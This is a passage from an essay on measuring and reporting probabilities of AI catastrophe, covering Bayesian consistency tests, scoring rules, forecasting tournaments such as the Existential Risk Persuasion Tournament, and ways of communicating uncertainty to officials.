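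Carlsmith warns against taking consistency too far. He argues that someone who said 0.00002% and now thinks 20% is right should not settle on a lower figure just to make their earlier self look rational. He says that he may have received enough new evidence to justify his own upward revision, or he may simply have been wrong in 2021.

### Measuring how much a credence moves

An outsider seldom knows what evidence a person saw or how it should have changed their credence. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test of Bayesian consistency that can be applied without this knowledge. It measures movement by squaring each change in a credence and adding up the squares. It measures uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so uncertainty is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a consistent Bayesian, the expected movement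 equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof is short. Let p be the present credence and q the next one, and write E for an average over the values that q might take. The martingale property says that E(q) = p. Then:

Expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E(q²) − 2p × E(q) + p² = E(q²) − p²

Expected fall in uncertainty = (p − p²) − (E(q) − E(q²)) = E(q²) − p²

For the person waiting for the safety report, the movement is 0.08², or 0.0064, whether they go from 10% to 18% or to 2%. Their uncertainty starts at 0.09 and changes to either 0.1476 or 0.0196. Those average 0.0836, so the expected fall in uncertainty is also 0.0064.

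If someone will eventually learn the truth, their uncertainty will end at zero, so their expected movement over the whole period equals their starting uncertainty. For someone who starts at 10%, their expected movement is 0.09. The following table compares four people who start at 10%.

| Successive credences | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 10%, 30%, 10% | 0.16 | 0 | +0.16 |
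| 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% | 0.0038 | −0.07 | +0.0738 |
| 10%, 5%, 2%, 1% | 0.0035 | 0.0801 | −0.0766 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first person has changed their mind four times and ended up as uncertain as before. The second has never changed direction but has become less certain. Among consistent people, cases like the second should balance cases like the third. If people who start with low estimates keep raising them and few lower them, the average difference will be positive, so the test can detect the pattern that worried Carlsmith. It can't detect every fault, since the fourth person passes even if they have ignored all the news.

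The first person's path doesn't prove inconsistency by itself, though it looks bad. Suppose that when they are at 10%, new evidence has a one in three chance of moving them to 30% and otherwise moves them to 0%. When they are at 30%, it has a seven in nine chance of moving them back to 10% and otherwise moves them to 100%. Both steps satisfy the martingale property. The chance of going up and down twice is then (1/3 × 7/9)², or 6.7%, so among the thousands of people discussing AI, some would do it by luck. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of squared changes in probability, and calculate that a consistent person who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of a total above 1.64. Exceeding that total would take more than 41 moves between 10% and 30%.

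An average over many people is much stronger evidence when their questions and evidence are unrelated. If that were true of ten people, the chance of all ten taking the first person's path would be at most about 1 in 500 billion. If all ten were instead following the same news about the same question and reasoned alike, the chance would still be 6.7%. This is a serious limitation for p(doom) estimates, because everyone who gives them is reacting to much the same events.

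### What real forecasters do

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data.

| Whose probabilities | Number of events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteer forecasters of world politics, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| A website's algorithm for baseball games | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Bettors on the Betfair exchange, during matches | 286,257 | 1.05 |

Consistent Bayesians would average 1 on this measure. The volunteers, from the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, moved their forecasts 20% too much. The excess was 32% when the economists left out the final step to the known outcome. That figure is the relevant one for extinction, because nobody will ever update an extinction forecast to a known outcome. On Betfair, most of the excess disappeared once the economists removed very small bets.

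Random error in the volunteers' figures could also produce excess movement, but the errors would have to be implausibly large, typically about 13 percentage points for a forecast near 50%. Volunteers who showed more excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to show more in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average.

A small bias can cause an excess of this size. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who discounted what they already knew each time they received news, by raising their prior odds to the power of 0.95 before multiplying by the likelihood ratio. Over 20 pieces of news, the simulated beliefs moved 14% too much. With a power of 0.85, the excess was 66%. Exaggerating each new piece of evidence had a milder effect, and giving new evidence too little weight made beliefs move too little.

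*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most headlines about AI are at best weak evidence about extinction, so people who adjust their p(doom) after each one probably adjust it too much. They may also adjust it too little after a rare event that strongly favors one model over another.

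### Revisions about AI risk

The clearest before-and-after figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper reports survey results from an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

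The average probability people gave for extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

| How much people already knew about the topic | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
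| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

The overall rise does not by itself show inconsistency. Anyone who had read the book's title knew which side Soares would take, so people who expected him to persuade them should have raised their estimates before they arrived. But all 89 heard the same talk, and he may have been more convincing than they expected. A 29 to 6 split is good evidence that the event changed people's answers, but it is only one event. To find out whether people generally revise upwards, researchers would need many events, including some with speakers who think the risk is small. They could also ask the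 audience beforehand what they expected to answer afterwards, which this survey did not do.

The survey has other weaknesses. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although anonymity should have reduced it. The second survey came straight after the event, so the results don't show whether the change lasted. People chose from seven ranges, and the averages use the midpoint of each range. Someone who moved from one range to the next might have changed their estimate by only one percentage point, but the analysis could count it as 20.

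The movement test would add little here, because the median attendee began in the 40% to 60% range and the test can't detect mistakes by people who start at 50%. Going from 50% to 70%, for example, produces a movement of 0.04 and lowers uncertainty by exactly 0.04.

Expert panels offer longer records but so far few repeated answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the two groups' medians ended only about five points closer together. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the institute's larger 2022 tournament had also failed to bring participants' views closer together. The median forecast on a public website or in the AI Impacts surveys can change because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind.

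A better source may be LEAP, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In mid-2025, the organisers asked the panel how likely AI was to reach various levels of impact by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. They repeated the question in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters expected a greater impact the second time. However, the question covers both good and bad impacts, and two answers nine months apart are too few to test consistency well.

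The panel has also begun to forecast harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on answers from May and June 2026, reports that experts and superforecasters think a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050. If the same people answer again every few months, researchers could compare how much their forecasts move with how much their uncertainty falls, without waiting to learn whether the harm occurs. Asking about many kinds of harm instead of one would help, because everyone would be reacting to the same news.

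It isn't clear whether anyone has applied the movement test to p(doom) figures. Augenblick and Rabin used no data on AI risk, and the Harvard study tested only whether answers had shifted. The test would also be a poor choice for people with very low estimates. Someone who goes from 0.1% to 1% and back, then repeats both changes, has a total movement of only 0.0003, less than a third of their starting uncertainty. Yet a consistent person has less than a 1% chance of doing this, because each tenfold rise can be at most 10% likely. It would be simpler to ask sceptics how likely they think their estimate is to ever reach 1%, and compare the answer with their current estimate.

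## Can anyone's calibration on catastrophic claims be measured?

A person's probabilities can pass every test of consistency and still be badly wrong. For example, someone who says 0.1% year after year always satisfies the martingale property, whatever the true risk. Researchers can only find out whether probabilities are accurate by comparing them with outcomes.

Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Calibration doesn't show whether they can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but can't say which days will be wet. Researchers therefore use scoring rules that measure both skills.

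### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score used in the world-politics tournament is twice the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10% scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 if the event doesn't happen and 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 if it does.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same forecast of 10% scores −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the event doesn't happen and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 if it does. Lower scores are better under both rules.

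Both are proper scoring rules, which means people get the best expected score by stating their true credence. The table shows this for someone whose credence is 10%.

| What they report | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.185 | 0.346 |
| 10% | 0.180 | 0.325 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.362 |

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most on events that almost nobody expects. If such an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 1.96, and one who gave it one in a million gets 2.00. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8, and a forecaster who said 0% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

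### Why one outcome can't score a distribution

If humanity survives to 2100, Harriet's 5.7% gets a Brier score of 0.0065, the same as a 5.7% from someone who guessed. The score depends only on the mean of her distribution, not on how her three models and their weights produced it.

A more elaborate rule might score the distribution directly, for example by scoring each value in it separately and averaging those scores by weight. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and spreads their weight evenly over every possible chance of heads. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, is 2/3 whichever way the coin lands. If they had claimed to be certain that the coin was fair, they would have scored 1/2. They would therefore get a better score by pretending to know more than they do.

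Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when they train programs to report how unsure they are of their own probabilities. Some have added a bonus for spreading the weights out, but if the bonus is too large, a program that has learned the true chance scores better by reporting uncertainty about it. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a rule that avoids both problems and concluded that there seems to be none.

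In the coin example, a person who knows that the coin is fair and a person who knows nothing about it both expect heads with probability 1/2. If a rule scores reports by whether the coin lands heads or tails, both people expect the same average score from any given report. The best report for one is also the best for the other, so no rule can give each of them a reason to prefer reporting their own true distribution.

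Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a mismatch between the forecast, which is about probabilities, and the observation, which is only an outcome. Scoring the forecast properly would require observing the probabilities themselves, and such data can't exist. As worded, one of their theorems also excludes scoring rules under which an honest report only ties with other reports. That looks too strong, because applying the Brier score to the mean of the distribution is such a rule and seems to meet the theorem's conditions. Even so, a rule that allows ties gives forecasters no reason to report their weights truthfully.

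Ana and Ben, the two engineers, both gave a 10% chance that the next AI system would get out of its test environment, so one test would give them the same score. Their distributions imply different predictions for a run of ten tests that share the same unknown chance of escape.

| Result of ten tests | Ana, Beta(1,9) | Ben, Beta(10,90) |
|---|---|---|
| No escapes | 47.4% | 36.5% |
| Exactly one escape | 26.3% | 36.9% |

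Ana scores better if no system escapes, and Ben scores better if one does. Their employer could compare their scores over many batches of ten tests, each batch with a new kind of system, to learn which of them better estimates how much the chance of escape varies.

### What can be scored instead

Many forecasts that bear on catastrophe can be checked. Forecasters can estimate a quantity, such as the cost of the largest training run or the best AI system's score on a test. Because the quantity will have a definite value, a whole distribution over it can be scored, as with the test questions in Cooke's method for weighting experts. Forecasters can also predict when a milestone will be reached, whether a precursor will occur, or how often a repeated event will happen, such as break-ins by AI agents.

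*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that nobody can be calibrated on AGI directly. It proposes frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It also says it is an open problem whether methods that work on short-term questions extend to long-term ones.

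Harriet and Omar's forecasts show what such scores can and can't measure. Both give catastrophe a 5.7% chance, but Harriet's models give a 34.5% chance to a year of fast AI progress and Omar's give 38%. If the year is fast, Harriet's logarithmic score is 1.06 and Omar's is 0.97. If it isn't, Harriet scores 0.42 and Omar 0.48, so one year hardly separates them. Twenty such questions might show who understands the pace of AI better. But none of them would test Harriet's belief that her runaway model makes catastrophe almost certain, or Omar's 57% for his gradual model, because those figures are about what happens after the precursors.

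Even on ordinary topics, it takes on the order of 100 separate questions to tell forecasters apart reliably, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a long record wouldn't help in judging extinction forecasts, because scores can't be used to identify someone who greatly overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true chance of every event they forecast. These chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true chance, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%.

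F is the better forecaster, but the two agree on 99% of events and differ only slightly on the rest. According to the essay, for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score, each must make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score. These estimates leave out constant factors, which bring the logarithmic figure closer to two billion.

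The numbers are so large because the essay has F and G forecast different sets of events. Much of each forecaster's score then depends on luck in which questions they get. Someone who gets many events with chances near 50% will score worse than someone who gets near-certainties, and this luck affects the scores much more than G's small fault does. If F and G answer the same questions, the luck cancels out.

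The following rough calculation is not in the essay. Write e for G's floor of 0.01. On an event with true chance p below e, G's logarithmic score is worse than F's by an expected amount of

p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)) ≈ p ln(p/e) + e − p

On all other events the gap is zero. Over all values of p from 0 to 1, the gap averages e²/4, or 0.000025 per question. It varies from question to question, because F does worse than G on the rare occasions when an unlikely event happens. Its variance is also about e²/4, which makes the standard deviation 0.005.

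After N questions, F's expected lead is 0.000025 × N and the typical size of the luck is 0.005 × √N. For a 95% chance of being ahead, F needs the lead to be about 1.645 times the luck:

√N = 1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025 ≈ 329, so N ≈ 108,000

Only about 1,100 of those questions have true chances below 1%, and the rest contribute nothing, so 1,100 questions are enough if all of them have chances that low. This calculation assumes luck follows a bell curve, which is a crude approximation when only five or six of the 1,100 events happen. A more exact version gives about 1,400 questions, or 140,000 if the chances are spread evenly. With the Brier score, the bell-curve method gives about 80,000 questions with evenly spread chances, instead of a trillion.

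So the essay is too pessimistic in calling this kind of overestimate "simply empirically undetectable". A larger error is even easier to detect. The essay contrasts a forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance with one who gives it a one-in-a-million chance. If someone gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. If each event really had a 1% chance, the probability that none would happen is only 5%.

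In practice, the essay's conclusion still holds for AI catastrophe, because nobody has a record of 1,100 settled forecasts about unlikely and unrelated events in AI. A researcher could easily collect thousands of unlikely events of other kinds, such as particular sports results, but being right about those would be weak evidence of good judgement about extinction. The essay makes the same point with the example of a forecaster who has an excellent record on elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year.

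### Whether scoring rewards high answers

The essay also claims that scoring rules encourage people to exaggerate. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes very low forecasts when the event happens, so it supposedly makes sense for someone with a wide range of estimates to report the higher end.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, which gives a mean of 5.05%. Their expected logarithmic scores are as follows.

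| What they report | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, the low end | 0.350 |
| 5.05%, the mean | 0.200 |
| 10%, the high end | 0.216 |

The scoring rule penalizes reporting the low end much more than reporting the high end, so the asymmetry is real. But reporting the mean scores best of the three, and a footnote to the essay acknowledges that proper scoring rules reward the mean. It adds that the median might be closer to what people intuitively call their true belief. The cosmologist's mean was far above his median because of his weights, not because of any scoring rule.

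The claim fits better when someone has a set of probabilities without weighting them. A person whose set runs from 0.1% to 10%, and who wants the best expected score in the worst case, should report 10%. By the same reasoning, someone whose set runs from 90% to 99.9% should report 90%. When the whole set lies on one side of 50%, this kind of caution moves the forecast towards 50%, so it would raise a sceptic's figure and lower a pessimist's.

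Paying forecasters for accurate predictions about extinction would push their forecasts down. They can collect a prize only if people survive, and then the lowest forecast scores best. Someone who believed there was a 10% chance of extinction would earn the most by reporting 0%.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. One response is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

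*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends dividing people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and find the best available answer, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

An example in the paper shows how the method can go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could all put in no effort and say 0, search the internet briefly and say 100 million, or do serious modelling and say 500 million. Each of these outcomes is stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. Serious modelling becomes the only stable outcome if Bob and Charlie know that at least one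 person will always do it, and if everyone believes that it leads to the same answer.

The other risk is that people leave out what they know. A forecaster who has read an obscure foreign article has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that if each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

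The researchers also tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast things such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices for the end of that month. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They told one group that prizes would depend on their Brier scores, another that prizes would depend on how closely they matched a panel of superforecasters, and the third that prizes would go to people drawn at random.

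| How participants could win | Number | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 |
| Matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the random-draw group's average error. On this measure, predicting the superforecasters worked as well as predicting the facts. On another measure, which used five points of each person's distribution instead of one, the reciprocal group was slightly less accurate than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61).

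This is good evidence that people take the task seriously. In that experiment, the 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on real outcomes, so the forecasts that others tried to match were tied to the facts. For extinction by 2100, however, both sides would be predicting people who will never learn the answer.

In that situation the method can reward forecasters for holding typical views. Suppose nine out of ten forecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%, and each assumes the others broadly agree with them. The nine will predict the median well and the one will predict it badly, whoever is right about extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds that once a tournament has published its medians, later forecasters can make small changes to them without doing much new work.

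### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its largest study of these questions, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, while others worked on biological, nuclear or other risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure, in which participants made their own forecasts on 59 questions, discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then joined mixed groups and forecast again.

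The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions with answers in 2024 and 2030. For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the others would say. It also paid for written explanations that other participants found persuasive.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction included a fall in population to below 5,000. The middle half of the AI experts gave between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

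The gap hardly closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money offered for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence, but less so if people look for support for what they already think once the risk of an embarrassing score becomes remote. Consistent with this, people strongly worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried others were.

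Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more ordinary explanations. One said that feedback often arrived more than a week later, when they had forgotten the details of the question, and that they knew their teammates only as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to arrange calls. However, regular video calls did little to close the gap in the smaller 2023 collaboration.

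People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. This may not mean that the low figures are more reliable, because superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters but no better at predicting the experts. Many superforecasters know one another's views from earlier tournaments, so their success may reflect familiarity rather than insight into extinction.

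How a question is asked can matter more than any of this. In a related survey of the public, answers given as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, implied probabilities about a million times lower than answers given as percentages. If someone's probability of extinction changes that much with the form of the question, they have no settled probability to score. An institute staff member, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that the tournament's participants were probably less affected. The institute had not tested them.

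### What 38 answers showed

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions. These 38 covered AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172 questions in all, apparently treating different dates and parts of a question separately.

The forecasts about AI were the least successful. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems achieved.

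| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, school competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results are independent, multiplying each column gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four depended on the same unexpected improvement in language models. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to the 2.5 to 1 between the averages. Either way, the results favour the experts on how fast AI improves, but someone can be right about that and wrong about whether people will control it.

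*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment that found the same tendency. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test results between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated the results, and the MATH results were far out in the tail of their forecast distributions.

The tournament's participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology by overestimating its progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines did. No general rule such as "technology moves faster than people think" would have corrected both errors.

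Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were nearly equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made it slightly more accurate than the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

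The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Always predicting no change will produce an excellent record until the first catastrophe, which is a reason for caution about using short-run scores to choose between p(doom) figures.

The institute then checked whether people with better accuracy scores gave different estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, then, the scores give no reason to trust people who say 0.1% over those who say 10%, or the reverse.

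The test was not strong enough to rule out a link between skill and risk estimates, because 38 overlapping questions measure skill poorly. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as about 0.15, roughly the smallest distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people. A commenter on the tournament's announcement points out that some of the most successful forecasters elsewhere, including the group Samotsvety and Metaculus's combined forecast, give higher figures for AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admits that this is a tiny and possibly biased selection.

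### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel began in 2025, after much better AI systems were released, so its members had a chance to learn from the earlier mistakes. Recent test results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report on the panel's fourth round.

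That comparison covers a few AI tests, and the institute does not appear to have published a full accuracy report for the panel. The comparison also does not show that the experts' estimates of harm are too low, since fast progress raised Harriet's p(doom) but lowered Omar's.

The panel could eventually provide a better test than the tournament, because the Forecasting Research Institute surveys panel members every month. In the spring of 2026, for example, it asked them about near-term results on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. After a few years, the institute may have enough answers to measure each member's skill at forecasting AI with much less noise, and could compare that skill with the same members' forecasts about major harm.

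More of the tournament's own questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The superforecasters' logarithmic score will be 4.6 if he has and 0.01 if he hasn't, while the experts' will be 2.4 or 0.09. The institute also plans to find out whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk from those who don't.

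## What should be reported to people who must act on the figure?

Governments and companies must make decisions about AI long before anyone can score forecasts of catastrophe. An official who asks Harriet for advice has no track record to judge her by, so the wording of her answer matters a lot. She could report the same belief in at least four ways.

| Kind of report | Harriet's version | What it leaves out |
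|---|---|---|
| Bare number | "5.7%" | How far news should move it |
| Rounded number or word | "About 5%" or "remote" | The same, and part of the estimate |
| Number with its resilience | "5.7%, but a year from now I will probably say about 12% or about 2%" | Why the news would matter |
| Models and weights | "5% on runaway AI, 70% on warning shots, 25% on hype", with the risk under each | How she chose the weights |

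### What rounding costs

Many people round their estimates because they think an exact figure would imply more knowledge than they have. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where vagueness did harm. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. The Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who drafted the report expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

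Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, warns that a numerical probability can suggest precision that doesn't exist. He asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from expressing greater conviction.

Researchers can test this objection on questions whose outcomes are known. Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions in the world-politics tournament. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and measured how much the Brier score worsened. Seven bands correspond to the scale of words from "remote" to "almost certain" that US intelligence analysts have used. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a claim is probably true.

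| Median increase in error | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people working in teams | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' losses from rounding look large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Even so, the most accurate forecasters lost the most information to rounding. For the average superforecaster, finer scales brought detectable gains up to about 11 bands. Training and teamwork were also associated with finer distinctions, whereas education and skill with numbers made almost no difference.

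Harriet's 5.7%, a typical sceptic's 0.1% and the 10% that many AI researchers give all fall in the lowest of the seven bands, which runs from 0 to 14%. If they all said "remote", an official would think they agreed, although 10% is a hundred times 0.1%. According to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, Jeffrey Friedman has noted that the gains in accuracy were especially large for very rare events.

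Among forecasts in the lowest and highest bands, rounding towards 7% or 93% increased the superforecasters' median error by 32%, which is a reason to let good forecasters give exact low figures. For the tournament's participants as a whole, the same rounding reduced the median error by 0.5%, although it raised the average error by 3.4%. An official who hears "0.1%" from a person with no forecasting record should bear in mind that the exact figure may be no more accurate than a rounded one.

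Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed. The results show that people's unrounded hunches about world politics contain real information, but not that anybody can tell a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 from a 6% chance.

### A precise number and how far it might move

Rounding is a poor way to express doubt, because listeners can't tell whether "10%" means exactly 10% or something between 5% and 20%. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) proposes giving the best estimate unrounded and stating its resilience separately.

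His example is a guess that there is a 12% chance of the United Nations declaring a famine in South Sudan this year. Someone who says "12%" may sound as though they are claiming to be accurate to the nearest point, and he imagines a listener replying, "Sure, Nostradamus". But if they round to 10%, anyone who uses the figure in a longer calculation starts with an error of a sixth. He would say "12%", then add that he expects another five hours of work to move the figure by 6%, presumably meaning six percentage points. This states the speaker's uncertainty directly, so listeners don't have to infer it from the number of digits.

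A person may also report a figure such as 12% because they are unsure whether to say 10% or 15% but lean towards 10%. Rounding the figure would discard that information.

The tournament data seem to count against such fine distinctions, because ordinary forecasters showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest ten points. Lewis replies that a small loss is hard to detect in forecasts that weren't very accurate, and that rounding could help only if the digits it removes were pure noise. That second point is convincing near the middle of the scale, but near the ends rounding can also help by correcting overconfidence, which may be why it slightly improved the crowd's most extreme forecasts.

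A statement of resilience has to be consistent with the number it accompanies. In another of his examples, someone's best guess is 0.37, and they expect an hour's thought to move it up or down by a factor of two, to 0.74 or 0.185. Their present credence must equal the average of their possible later ones, so they should think the fall twice as likely as the rise:

1/3 × 0.74 + 2/3 × 0.185 = 0.37

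If they think the two are equally likely, the average is about 0.46, and they should say so now.

The speaker also has to name what they are comparing the estimate with. Lewis suggests the speaker's own view after more work, the median of a group of superforecasters, or the verdict of an imaginary expert panel. For extinction, the speaker's own later view has an advantage, because they can check after a year how far their estimate has moved. That would show whether they knew how unsettled the estimate was, though not whether it was right.

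He accepts that all this is excessive when the stakes are low. A friend going into town can say "back in quarter of an hour" without describing how an hour's reflection might change the estimate. When a commenter asks whether such qualifications would be too clumsy in a document for the general public, he replies that he thinks they are usually worth including, though he concedes that many readers distrust any attempt to put numbers on uncertainty.

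### Intervals from language models

A single estimate can also hide a change in uncertainty. When the 241 language models in Kauk's study reasoned for longer, their estimates stayed near 10% but the upper ends of their intervals rose. Someone who saw only the estimates would conclude that the extra reasoning had made no difference.

The spread of answers across models would also have been misleading. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for those released later, but the upper ends of the models' intervals rose over the same period. The newer models' estimates were therefore closer together, even though each model's stated uncertainty was greater.

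Kauk warns that the answers "are not independent judgments", so an official shouldn't treat the higher upper bounds as a discovery about AI. The prompt also didn't specify whether the bounds on "the probability" were for a physical chance or for the model's own answer after more thought.

### Three kinds of confidence

Intelligence agencies often attach "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence to a judgement instead of a range. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017) that this one label mixes up three things an official needs to know separately.

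Analysts can report three things alongside the figure. The first is the reliability of the available evidence, meaning how little the conclusion depends on what the analyst assumed at the start. The second is the range of reasonable opinion, meaning how widely sensible people could differ. The third is responsiveness to new information, meaning how far the analyst expects the estimate to move with the time and money available for further study. Responsiveness is the opposite of resilience, and it is the only one of the three that depends on the decision, because an official who can wait a year can learn more than one who has to act tonight.

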